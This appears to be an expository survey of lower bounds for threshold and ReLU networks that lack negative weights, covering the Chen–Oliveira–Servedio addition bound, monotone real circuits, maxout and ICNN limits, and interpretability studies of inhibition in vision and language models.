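Exponential lower bounds are known for two-layer circuits with small weights in the first layer. Bun and Juvekar (October 2026), in *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection*, found functions F that have polynomial-size circuits of this kind, although computing the AND of F on two separate inputs in such a circuit requires 2^(c√n) gates. These bounds rest on sign rank, a matrix measure that is low for every function with a small circuit of this kind. The method does not extend to large weights in the first layer. Chattopadhyay and Mande (2017), in *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy*, constructed a function with exponentially high sign rank that has a linear-size two-layer circuit with large weights.

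| threshold circuits | largest proven number of gates | hard function |
|---|---|---|
| d layers, positive weights | 2^(c·n^(1/(2d))) | AND/OR tree with d + 1 layers |
| two layers, small weights in the first | 2^(cn) | inner product modulo 2 |
| two layers, any weights | n^(2.5−ε) | a function in E^NP |
| three layers, small weights | about n^1.5 | a function in P |

A lower bound that OpenAI published in 2026 concerns constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates with negated inputs, so it does not change the results above. For three layers, the best lower bound had for decades been Johan Håstad's 2^(c√n), from the 1980s. OpenAI's function needs circuits larger than that for every constant c, and Li and Zhong (2026), in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, raised the bound to 2^(c√(n log n)). Constant-depth AND/OR circuits need exponential size even for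 majority, which a single threshold gate can compute.

The lack of lower bounds also makes it hard to interpret the failures of trained networks. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, trained transformers on trees in which each node is the majority of the three nodes below it. With 729 leaves, the transformers were right 68.4% of the time, and a network that received only the share of ones among the leaves was right 68.3% of the time. Nobody knows whether this function is in TC⁰, so the failure could reflect a limit of transformers. For the smaller trees, at least, the failure came from the training, because accuracy became nearly perfect when the transformers also learned the values of intermediate nodes.

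### How carrying uses subtraction

The functions fₖ need several layers whatever the signs of the weights. Addition provides an example that a single neuron can compute. Let U_{k,N} be the function that takes k numbers of N bits each and outputs 1 if their sum is at least 2^N, so that it overflows. For two three-bit numbers x and y, one gate with positive weights is enough:

4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 4y₁ + 2y₂ + y₃ ≥ 8.

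The weights double with every column. For 64-bit numbers the largest is 2⁶³, and a sum of that size loses its last digits in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. This is a reason to compute U_{k,N} with small weights. Theorists study this with majority circuits, in which every wire has weight 1 or −1, so a weight of w requires w parallel wires. The circuit's size is its number of wires.

Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov proved in 1992 that, if negative weights are allowed, any threshold circuit with d layers has an equivalent majority circuit with d + 1 layers and polynomial size. Their proof did not construct the circuit, but Mikael Goldmann and Marek Karpinski gave a construction in 1993. They noticed that their majority circuit contains negative weights even if the original circuit has none, and asked whether an efficient construction with constant depth could avoid them.

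Carrying shows what subtraction contributes. Take 4 + 3 + 1 in binary:

| | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| column total | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| carry m | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| remaining digit (total − 2m) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The remaining digits form the number 6. The carry moves one column to the left, where it is worth 2, so the total is 6 + 2 = 8. Each remaining digit is the parity of its column, and computing it requires a weight of −2 on the carry, as in the circuit for the parity of three bits.

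If the last number is 0, there are no carries and the remaining digits form 7. Raising that number to 1 raises U_{3,3} from 0 to 1 but lowers the remaining digits to 6. A positive circuit can compute U_{3,3} but not these digits. If the circuit carried without subtracting, it would count the carried amount twice. For 3 + 3 + 0, it would leave 3 in place, carry 6, and wrongly signal an overflow because 3 + 6 = 9.

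With subtraction, this step turns three numbers into two with the same sum, and it handles all columns at once. Chen, Oliveira and Servedio apply it repeatedly to (log N)^c numbers, for a small constant c, until two are left. Each bit of these two depends on at most log N of the original bits, so a table with polynomially many rows can specify it. Two N-bit numbers overflow if some column contains two 1s and every column to its left contains at least one 1. The computation fits into a polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with only three layers.

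### Carrying without subtraction

A positive circuit can divide the numbers into blocks of columns. For each block, it computes whether the block overflows on its own and whether it overflows with a carry from the right. Both conditions are monotone. Together they act like the two bits of a single column, where two 1s produce a carry, one 1 passes on an incoming carry, and two 0s stop it.

For two 64-bit numbers, eight blocks of eight columns require 16 gates in the first layer and one in the second. Each gate has weights from 1 to 128, which take 510 wires, so the 17 gates take 8,670. The single gate with weights up to 2⁶³ would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ wires, counted the same way.

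This is a large improvement, but the number of wires still grows exponentially with √N. Thomas Hofmeister's 1992 paper "The power of negative thinking in constructing threshold circuits for addition" proves that two layers cannot do much better without negative weights, since positive majority circuits of that depth need at least 2^(c√N) wires for U_{2,N}. With a third layer, about N² wires are enough for two numbers, because the overflow condition for their columns is an OR of ANDs of ORs. A lower bound for greater depths therefore had to involve more than two numbers.

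### The theorem of Chen, Oliveira and Servedio

Chen and colleagues answered Goldmann and Karpinski's question in 2015, by using d numbers for circuits with d layers. Let d ≥ 2, n ≥ 2^(60d) and N ≥ (2¹³n)^d. Then every majority circuit with d layers and only positive weights that computes U_{d,N} has at least

2^(n/2^(60d))

wires. For any fixed d, the bound grows as 2^(c·N^(1/d)). The block construction extends to more layers and more numbers and matches this bound up to the constant in the exponent. The constants are too extreme for the theorem to apply to numbers of realistic length, since even for two layers it requires N to be at least 2²⁶⁶.

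The proof begins with a single gate. In the test inputs without an overflow, every column contains exactly one 1, as in 10 + 5 (1010 + 0101). Those with an overflow follow this pattern until a random column, which contains two 1s, and have only 0s after it, as in 8 + 8 (1000 + 1000) and 10 + 6 (1010 + 0110). To accept 8 + 8 and reject 10 + 5, a gate must give the second 1 in the first column more weight than all the 1s in the later columns of 10 + 5 together. The same holds at the other columns, so a gate that is right for many columns needs exponentially large weights.

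For deeper circuits, Chen and colleagues replace each column with a section that contains a smaller hard problem, then fill in the sections at random from left to right. If a subcircuit with only positive weights outputs 0 when all the remaining sections contain only 1s, it outputs 0 whatever those sections contain. Likewise, if it outputs 1 when they contain only 0s, it always outputs 1. As long as the circuit distinguishes the two kinds of test input well, each new section has a reasonable chance of making a certain share of the top gate's inputs constant. If the circuit has too few wires, all of these inputs become constant early on. The argument does not work with negative weights, because a subcircuit that outputs 0 when the remaining inputs are all 1 could still output 1 for other values of those inputs.

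The bound also applies to the function with (log N)^c numbers, since setting all but d of them to 0 leaves U_{d,N}. Three-layer circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute this monotone function in polynomial size, but positive majority circuits of any constant depth need exponential size. Miklós Ajtai and Yuri Gurevich had proved a weaker separation in 1987. It applied only to monotone circuits of AND and OR gates, and such circuits of size n^(log n) can compute their function.

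More layers can make up for the lack of negative weights. Amos Beimel and Enav Weinreb showed in 2005 that any threshold gate with N positively weighted inputs has a polynomial-size monotone circuit with depth proportional to log N, if OR gates may have any number of inputs. One way to build it is to add the weights in binary, including each weight only if its input is 1, and to combine the carries of neighbouring blocks in pairs. Replacing every gate of a positive-weight threshold circuit in this way increases its size only polynomially, so the exponential lower bounds for matching and for Tardos's function also apply to these threshold circuits, however large the weights and however many layers there are.

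For addition, circuits with only positive weights need exponentially many connections only if both their depth and their weights are limited. At constant depth and with small weights, negative weights can save exponentially many connections, even for a function that a single neuron with positive weights can compute. That neuron needs enough precision for weights that double with every column.

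## Neural networks with only non-negative weights, 1997 to 2026

For clique and similar functions, the lower bounds for circuits of AND and OR gates also hold for networks with non-negative weights whose neurons output graded values. Most neurons in modern networks are of this kind. The argument for threshold gates does not cover them, because it relies on each gate outputting only 0 or 1, which lets a small circuit of AND and OR gates replace a threshold gate with positive weights. A graded signal could in principle replace many Boolean ones, since one real number can encode an entire input.

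### Monotone real circuits

A monotone real circuit has Boolean inputs and a Boolean output, but its gates pass real numbers to one another. Each gate may compute any non-decreasing function of two numbers. In *Lower bounds for resolution and cutting plane proofs and monotone computations* (1997), Pudlák extended Razborov's method to these circuits and proved an exponential lower bound for clique. Armin Haken and Stephen Cook independently used a different technique to prove one for a similar problem. Both results are surprising because Rosenbloom showed that the same gates can compute every slice function in linear size.

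Pudlák was studying cutting plane proofs, which show that a system of linear inequalities has no solution in whole numbers. If the coefficients in such a proof are small, a Boolean circuit can simulate it. Large coefficients require gates that compute with real numbers.

The textbook chapter *Monotone Circuits* gives a simple proof by Avi Wigderson. He replaces each real-valued signal g by Boolean statements of the form "g is at least a". If a gate computes a non-decreasing function φ of two signals g and h, then φ(g, h) ≥ a holds exactly when there are numbers b and c with

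g ≥ b, h ≥ c and φ(b, c) ≥ a.

For example, if g and h take the values 0, 1 and 2, then g + h ≥ 2 means "g ≥ 2, or h ≥ 2, or both g ≥ 1 and h ≥ 1". Each statement about a gate's output is therefore an OR of ANDs of statements about its inputs. A gate may take up to 2ⁿ different values, so approximating each statement separately would add far too many errors. But the statements are nested (g ≥ 5 implies g ≥ 4), so all of them together add hardly more errors than a single Boolean gate does.

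A network with non-negative weights can be rewritten as a monotone real circuit with at most one gate per connection. For instance, the neuron ReLU(2x + 3y + z − 4) splits into the gates u = 2x + 3y and ReLU(u + z − 4). This works for any non-decreasing activation function, including the ReLU, the sigmoid and the threshold. A network whose output is above some fixed value for every graph with a clique and below it for every other graph therefore needs exponentially many neurons, whatever its depth. Pudlák's proof uses only the two kinds of test graph, so the bound also holds for Tardos's function.

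Later results cover more gates and more functions. Jukna's *Combinatorics of Monotone Computations* allows gates that compute any non-decreasing function of up to d numbers, including functions that can't be split into smaller steps. Hrubeš and Pudlák proved superpolynomial bounds for monotone real circuits that only approximately decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable.

These results depend on every gate being monotone. If one gate could compute an arbitrary function of a single number, which no ordinary neuron can do, then n − 1 gates of the form u + 2v could turn the input bits into a binary number, and the last gate could map that number to the correct output. This circuit would compute any Boolean function with one non-monotone gate, whereas Markov's theorem may require about log n NOT gates.

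### Which functions remain possible

Without a limit on the number of neurons, networks can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) show in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* that this is no longer true without negative weights. Their example is a continuous version of XOR, x + y − 2xy, which is 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (1, 1). Without negative weights the network is monotone, so its output can't decrease as y rises from 0 to 1, and it must be wrong by at least 1/2 at one of the two points.

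They also describe the consequences for sorting points in the plane into two classes. If a monotone network puts a point in the upper class, it also puts every point above it and to its right there. The boundary between the classes therefore can't slope upwards. Neither class can be a closed patch surrounded by the other, and neither can consist of separate pieces, since a path up and to the right connects every point of the upper class to the top right corner.

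Wang and colleagues suggest that this limit helps explain why nervous systems with inhibition largely replaced purely excitatory ones. The jellyfish they discuss have only excitatory connections, yet switch between slow swimming while feeding and rapid escape by changing the properties of their ion channels. The theorem shows that inhibition lets networks compute more functions, but not that this advantage drove evolution.

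Adding loops to a network does not remove the restriction. In *Positive Neural Networks in Discrete Time Implement Monotone-Regular Behaviors*, Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015) studied networks of threshold neurons that contain loops and receive a new set of active inputs at every time step. When the weights are non-negative, activating more inputs never stops an output neuron from firing, so such a network can detect "a, and later b", but not "a, and later b, with no c in between".

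Threshold neurons with non-negative weights can, however, approximate every continuous monotone function. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers are enough for any number of inputs d, where the best earlier construction needed d + 1. Suppose the network has to fit the prices of three houses:

| house | area (m²) | rooms | price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 200 |
| B | 60 | 4 | 250 |
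| C | 100 | 4 | 400 |

The first layer compares a new house with each known one on each feature, checking for example whether its area is at least 80 m² and whether it has at least 2 rooms. In the second layer, one AND gate per known house fires if the new house is at least as good as that house in every feature. In the third layer, one OR gate per known house fires if the new house is at least as good as that house or a more expensive one. The last layer adds up the steps in price, here 200, 50 and 150, for the OR gates that fire. A house with 90 m² and 5 rooms is at least as good as A and B but not C, so the network outputs 200 + 50 = 250. This is the highest price among the known houses that the new one matches or exceeds. To approximate a function, the network fits the function's values on a fine grid.

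One layer of gates followed by a weighted sum is not enough. For example, it cannot fit the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) with value 0 and (1, 1) with value 1. Any gate that fires at (0, 0) fires at all four points and only adds a constant. If any other gate fires at (1, 1), then w₁ + w₂ reaches its threshold, so 2w₁ or 2w₂ does too, and the gate also fires at (2, 0) or (0, 2). The value at (1, 1) is therefore at most the sum of the values at those two points, which is 0. Mikulincer and Reichman's version leaves out (0, 0), but the gates x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 with a constant of −1 at the output fit the three remaining points. Nobody knows whether three layers are always enough.

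Universality says little about size. If a function of d inputs between 0 and 1 changes by at most L times the distance between two points, the construction approximates it to within ε using

(d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d

neurons. For ten inputs, L = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is about 10¹⁶. Mikulincer and Reichman also tested the construction numerically. For the length of a vector with six coordinates, which ranges from 0 to 2.45, a grid of 4,096 points still left an error of about 0.7.

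Some of this extra size is unavoidable. Consider n data points, each larger in every coordinate than the one before and each with a different value to fit. A threshold gate with non-negative weights switches on at most once along this sequence. At least one gate in the first layer must switch between each point and the next, so the layer needs at least n − 1 gates. Unrestricted threshold networks can fit n well-separated points with a number of neurons proportional to √n.

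### An exponential gap for real inputs

The gap becomes exponential for a version of Tardos's function with real inputs. The original function takes a graph, with one bit for each possible edge. Mikulincer and Reichman replace each bit with a number between 0 and 1 and treat it as the probability that the edge is present. Their function averages Tardos's function over the resulting random graphs. It is monotone, because making edges more likely can't lower the average, and it agrees with the original when every input is 0 or 1.

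If a threshold network with non-negative weights approximates this function with error less than 1/2, then rounding its output on Boolean inputs gives Tardos's function exactly. The network must therefore have exponentially many neurons, by the lower bound for threshold circuits with positive weights.

An unrestricted network needs only polynomially many gates. It computes Tardos's function on a polynomial number of random graphs with the given edge probabilities and averages the results. The network is deterministic because, with enough samples, some fixed choice of the random numbers works for all inputs and can be built into the weights and biases. One gate generates each edge by comparing its probability with a fixed number, and averaging requires only positive weights, so only the computation of Tardos's function uses subtraction.

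Mikulincer and Reichman thought that proving a similar gap for sigmoid neurons would require new ideas. For Tardos's function, the lower bound for monotone real circuits already applies to sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, since these circuits allow any non-decreasing activation function.

### ReLU neurons can compute AND but not OR

Requiring non-negative weights limits ReLU neurons more than threshold neurons. The ReLU is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. Sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, and applying a ReLU to a convex function gives another convex function. So a ReLU network with non-negative weights computes a convex function of its inputs, however deep it is.

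The square root is monotone but not convex. Suppose a convex function F approximates it on the interval from 0 to 1 with error at most e. Because F is convex, F(1/4) is at most ¾F(0) + ¼F(1), which is at most ¾e + ¼(1 + e) = ¼ + e. But F(1/4) must also be at least ½ − e, so e is at least 1/8, the constant that Mikulincer and Reichman give. A network of threshold neurons can approximate the square root as closely as desired with a step function.

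On Boolean inputs there is a second restriction. A function is supermodular if switching on one input never adds less when more of the other inputs are already on. In symbols, for any two sets S and T of active inputs,

F(S) + F(T) ≤ F(S ∪ T) + F(S ∩ T).

Every ReLU network with non-negative weights is supermodular. The inputs themselves are, and so are sums of supermodular functions with non-negative weights. It remains to check the ReLU. Let g be a neuron's weighted sum, with values a on S ∩ T, b on S, c on T and d on S ∪ T. Since g is increasing and supermodular, a is the smallest of the four and d is at least b + c − a. Both b and c lie between a and b + c − a, and the two pairs have the same sum. A convex function has a larger total at the outer pair, so

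ReLU(b) + ReLU(c) ≤ ReLU(a) + ReLU(b + c − a) ≤ ReLU(a) + ReLU(d).

The last step holds because the ReLU never decreases.

AND satisfies this condition, but OR does not. Switching on y raises x AND y from 0 to 1 only when x is on, whereas it raises x OR y from 0 to 1 only when x is off.

| x | y | ReLU(x + y − 1) | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
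| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The third column is AND and has only positive weights, while the last is OR and needs a negative weight. Without negative weights, the output must be wrong by at least 1/4 for some input, and the best possible approximation is 1/4 + (x + y)/2.

The same holds for every other monotone function that is not an AND. Suppose the output is exactly 0 or 1 on every Boolean input, and two different sets S and T of active inputs both make it 1. Then F(S) + F(T) is 2, so F(S ∩ T) must also be 1. Repeating this leaves a single smallest set that makes the output 1. So the only Boolean functions that ReLU networks with non-negative weights can compute exactly, with any number of layers, are constants, single inputs and ANDs of inputs.

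A threshold at the output changes this, because the network then only has to produce larger values where the answer is 1 than where it is 0. For example, ReLU(x + y) ≥ 1 computes OR. With a final threshold, a network can compute any monotone Boolean function by using one AND neuron for each minimal set of inputs that makes the function 1, then checking whether the sum of these neurons is at least 1. There may be exponentially many such sets. For clique, every design needs exponentially many neurons, by the bound on monotone real circuits.

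The threshold acts only at the end, however, and the signals between neurons remain graded. Take (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄), and try to compute it with

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₃ + x₄) − 1).

The result is correctly 1 for the input 1010, but it is also 1 for 1100, where the answer is 0. For 1100, the first OR outputs 2, which makes up for the second OR's 0. Subtracting ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the first OR and ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1) from the second corrects the error by limiting each OR to 1. Four AND neurons, one for each way of taking one input from each pair, would also work. With twenty pairs, that design needs about a million AND neurons, while the limited ORs need 40 neurons and one more for the final AND.

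The difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. It is therefore a monotone function of z, and the negative weights here do not detect the absence of anything. They make the output level off, which threshold and sigmoid neurons do without subtraction but ReLU neurons cannot.

### The maximum of several numbers

On Boolean inputs, the maximum of x and y is x OR y, so a ReLU network with non-negative weights can't compute the maximum either, even though the maximum is monotone and convex. In *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger result that the average error of such a network over the unit square can't fall below a fixed positive constant.

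Their proof uses slopes. In a ReLU network with non-negative weights, raising any input can only increase the slope of the output with respect to each input. The maximum behaves differently. At x = 0.5 and y = 0.4 it rises with x at a slope of 1, but when y increases to 0.9 that slope drops to 0. With subtraction, a single ReLU neuron is enough:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

This formula subtracts only an input. Input-convex neural networks (ICNNs) allow negative weights on the inputs but nowhere else. Their outputs are still convex but no longer necessarily monotone. On Boolean inputs, they can compute XOR as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). Threshold circuits with negated inputs need no other negative weights, because De Morgan's laws can move every negation to the inputs by swapping AND and OR. An ICNN can't use the same conversion, because it would turn a maximum into a minimum, which is not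 convex.

The restriction can force a network to use more layers. An ordinary network can find the maximum of n numbers by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the winners, and so on. An ICNN can't compare two winners, because that requires subtracting one computed value from another. It can instead compare its current maximum with one new input at a time, which takes n − 1 layers of ReLU neurons, and Bakaev and colleagues prove that no ICNN can do it with fewer. They also report a recent proof that unrestricted networks need only two such layers to compute any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces.

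| ReLU network | layers needed for the maximum of 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|
| non-negative weights | impossible |
| negative weights on inputs only | 999 |
| any whole-number weights | 10 |
| any weights | 2 |

These are numbers of layers, not of neurons.

Depth also matters for functions that ReLU networks with non-negative weights can compute. One such function is the final value of a running total that resets to 0 whenever it would become negative. For the inputs 3, −5 and 2, the total goes 3, 0, 2. With non-negative weights, computing the final value for n numbers requires exactly n layers.

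### Networks as linear programs

ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot compute the maximum of two numbers, but maxout networks with the same restriction can. A maxout neuron outputs the largest of a few weighted sums of its inputs, so one neuron can compute the maximum. With enough neurons, maxout networks with non-negative weights can compute every monotone convex function with finitely many linear pieces.

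Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, answer this question for some problems by turning the network into a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. They replace each neuron that computes z = max(p, q) with the two inequalities z ≥ p and z ≥ q, then minimise the network's output. If no later weight is negative, lowering z can never raise the output, so at the minimum z can equal the larger of p and q. A network with s such neurons becomes a linear program with 2s inequalities. If a later weight were negative, raising z could lower the output, and the minimum would no longer match what the network computes.

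So if a problem requires a large linear program, it also requires a large network of this kind. Thomas Rothvoss proved that any linear program for maximum-weight matching in a general graph has exponentially many inequalities. ICNNs and maxout networks with non-negative weights therefore need exponential size for matching, although Edmonds's algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether unrestricted networks of polynomial size can solve it exactly for all real weights.

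In maxout networks, all subtraction can move to the end. As with arithmetic circuits, each value is written as a difference, and

max(p − q, r − s) = max(p + s, r + q) − (q + s).

Any maxout network is therefore the difference of two maxout networks with non-negative weights, and Bakaev and colleagues note that these have the same size. Hertrich and Loho accordingly express an unrestricted network as a difference of two linear programs, but they have no useful lower bound on the size of such differences.

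### Spanning trees

*ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation* (Hertrich and Sering, 2021) constructs a ReLU network with O(n³) neurons that computes the weight of a minimum spanning tree for a graph with n vertices. A minimum spanning tree connects all the vertices without forming a loop and has the smallest total edge weight of any tree that does so. The usual algorithms for finding one sort the edges or decide between cases, which a ReLU network can't do directly because its output changes continuously with its inputs.

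The method removes one vertex at a time. Let m be the weight of the lightest edge at the vertex v. Add m to the total. Then take every two neighbours of v, with edges of weight a and b to v, and connect them by an edge of weight

a + b − m,

unless they already have a lighter one. The tree in the smaller graph then accounts for the rest of the weight. For example, let v have edges of weight 1 and 3 to two neighbours, which share an edge of weight 5. Removing v adds 1 to the total and replaces the 5 with 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The total is 4, the weight of the two edges at v. Without the subtraction, the new edge would weigh 4 and the total would be 5, because the lightest edge would count twice. Each of the n vertices has at most about n²/2 pairs of neighbours, which gives the bound of O(n³).

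Stasys Jukna and Hannes Seiwert proved in 2019 that circuits with only maximum (or minimum) and addition gates need exponential size for the same problem. Hertrich, Kober and Loho (2025), in *Arithmetic Circuits and Neural Networks for Regular Matroids*, extend the O(n³) construction to a wider class of problems and note that, by Jukna and Seiwert's bound, the construction needs subtraction.

This bound does not immediately apply to neural networks with non-negative weights, because they can also multiply by constants such as 1/2. The linear programming method doesn't help either, since spanning trees have a linear program with only O(n³) inequalities. *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (Hertrich and Stargalla, October 2026) solved the problem for directed spanning trees, which have directed edges and a fixed root. Unrestricted networks need only O(n³) neurons, while maxout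 networks with non-negative weights and ICNNs need at least 2^(cn). The proof resembles the one for arithmetic circuits without subtraction. A small network can combine only a few simple pieces, and each piece covers an exponentially small share of the trees. Since an unrestricted network is the difference of two maxout networks with non-negative weights, a single subtraction at the end accounts for the entire gap.

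The corresponding bound for neural networks is still open for undirected trees. Hertrich and Stargalla also prove an exponential bound for the assignment problem, which pairs workers with jobs to maximize total value, but nobody has found an unrestricted network of polynomial size for this problem.

| model | what may be negative | exponential size proved for |
|---|---|---|
| threshold neurons, non-negative weights | biases | Tardos's function extended to real inputs |
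| ReLU neurons, non-negative weights, final threshold | biases | clique |
| maxout neurons, non-negative weights | biases | matching, assignment, directed spanning trees |
| ICNNs | biases, weights on inputs | matching, assignment, directed spanning trees |
| maximum and addition gates | no weights | assignment, directed and undirected spanning trees |
| unrestricted ReLU networks | biases, all weights | no function computable in polynomial time |

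The last row concerns exact computation for all real inputs. Hertrich and Sering point out that on Boolean inputs, ReLU networks can simulate AND, OR and NOT gates, so polynomial-size networks can solve every problem in P.

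## Inhibition observed in trained networks, 2020 to 2026

About half of the weights in a typical trained network are negative, as Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) note in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*. Researchers can learn little from that share about what the weights do, because some have no effect on the output, like the −1 in 2x − y ≥ 1 when x and y are 0 or 1, and others may only cancel interference from superposition. To learn more, they have to examine individual weights, delete them, or retrain the network without them. The first detailed examples came from vision networks.

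### Dog heads facing left and right

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. These neurons respond to a curved line in one orientation, and each receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Earlier detectors with a similar orientation excite it at every point along the curve, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it there. Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand according to this scheme, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

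A larger circuit detects dog heads over three layers. It has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, and at the end both excite neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either direction. Olah and colleagues note that this gives the circuit some properties of XOR.

Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. A much simplified version of the circuit is

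ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L),

which is the formula that computes XOR in an ICNN. The inhibition in a real network may be weaker. With half the strength, the formula becomes ReLU(L − R/2) + ReLU(R − L/2).

| L | R | output, full inhibition | output, half inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weaker version computes OR, a monotone function, on inputs of 0 and 1. But it isn't monotone on graded inputs, because weak evidence for a right-facing head lowers the output from 1 to 0.8. A truth table therefore may not show what inhibition does in a network with graded signals.

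Separate pathways allow the network to check that parts fit together. For example, the neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. The network could have used a simpler design that looks for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

The evidence for the dog circuit came from reading weights and looking at the images that activate each neuron. Olah and colleagues had not yet tested the circuit by editing the weights, and they mention more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, so it is unclear how much the final neurons depend on the mutual inhibition. Many of the weights they show, including those of the curve detectors, are products of two successive sets of weights, and this multiplication ignores the ReLU between them. The product of two negative weights is positive, but inhibiting an inhibitory neuron raises the later neuron's activation only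 if the inhibitory neuron would otherwise have been active.

### Images that excite and inhibit a neuron at once

Explanations of vision networks usually describe features as built from parts, such as a rabbit detector built from detectors for legs, ears and eyes. Hamblin and colleagues call this account incomplete because it leaves out inhibition. Inhibition changes a ReLU neuron's output only if the neuron would otherwise be active, since the output is 0 whether the input is −1 or −100. Searching for the image that gives the neuron its lowest input may therefore reveal very little about inhibition.

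Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(e − i), where e is its total excitation and i its total inhibition.

| image | e | i | output | output without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most exciting | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| most inhibiting | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| exciting and inhibiting | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Only the third image, which researchers call a maximally tense image, shows what the negative weights are for. Without them, the neuron would respond to such images by mistake.

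In the first layer, swapping light and dark turns an exciting pattern into an inhibiting one, so people can learn to predict a neuron's most inhibiting images from its most exciting ones. They cannot learn to do this for neurons in later layers, so finding what inhibits those neurons requires looking at their most inhibiting images directly.

Hamblin and colleagues propose that every feature has an "inhibitory surround", which keeps the neuron from responding to things that share parts with its target. Many features can then use the same parts. They tested the idea by deleting inhibitory connections and developed a way to generate images of a feature's surround. The speech-verb neuron described earlier fits this pattern, because "thought" and "believed" appear in much the same places as "said" but inhibit the neuron.

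### Objects and backgrounds

Negative weights also seem to carry different content from positive ones. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce (*Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, 2026) deleted either the positive or the negative inputs to units in image classifiers and generated images of what the units then responded to. Deleting positive inputs disrupted the object and its coarse structure, while deleting negative inputs mainly changed the background texture.

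They also measured how closely networks follow Dale's law, the neuroscience rule that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Artificial neurons don't have to obey this rule, but networks whose last layer followed it more closely were more accurate. This is a correlation, and better training could produce both the closer match and the higher accuracy. In the middle layers, the channels with the most consistently positive outputs responded to compact, object-like patterns, while those with the most consistently negative outputs responded to patterns spread across the background.

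The division also appeared in networks trained without labels, and it was stronger in networks that resist adversarial images. As expected, it disappeared when the activation function could return negative values. A negative weight on a negative signal increases the target's input, so the sign of a weight no longer shows whether a unit excites or inhibits its target.

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found signs of a similar division in the visual cortex of monkeys. When they cleared the background around a neuron's preferred feature, the neuron responded more strongly, probably because it received less inhibition. They inferred the drop in inhibition from the neurons' responses and from models fitted to those responses.

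The division is a tendency with exceptions. In InceptionV1, the two pathways for dog heads inhibit each other, although both detect objects.

### Heads that suppress words

Language models compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model uses attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each select earlier words and copy information from them. Name-mover heads raise the logits of the names they attend to. S-inhibition heads make the name-mover heads attend less to the repeated subject, John, and so mostly copy Mary. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on other sentences, the name-mover heads attended more to John.

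S-inhibition acts on the scores that determine where a head attends. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are never negative. S-inhibition can therefore stop John from being copied, but it does not subtract John from the prediction.

Other heads, called "negative name movers", do subtract. They lower the logits of the names they attend to, including the correct one, which makes the model worse at this task. Callum McDougall and colleagues explained one of these heads in 2023 by studying it on ordinary text. If earlier layers already predict a word that occurred before, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. This "copy suppression" keeps the model from being too confident that a word will be repeated, and it accounts for about three quarters of the head's effect. This general correction is unhelpful on the task's sentences because the right answer is a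 name that has already appeared.

In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked at how each neuron's output weights affect the logits, and found suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a group of related words. These neurons are most common in the last layers, and they appeared again in models trained from different random starting points.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that also found attention heads that suppress the words they attend to. One feature can inhibit another too, and neither kind of inhibition requires the word "not". In Anthropic's Claude, for example, features for familiar names inhibit "can't answer" features.

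### How models process "not"

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by promoting animals in general and suppressing amphibians, or by constructing a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes words like "mammal". Zhou and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In the first test, six models received 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "not". The models gave the correct answer a higher logit than the wrong one in 92% to 97% of cases without the negation, but in only 45% to 58% with it, producing sentences like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Adding the negation still shifted the logits towards the correct answer in at least 95% of cases, so the models were processing "not", but something else outweighed its effect.

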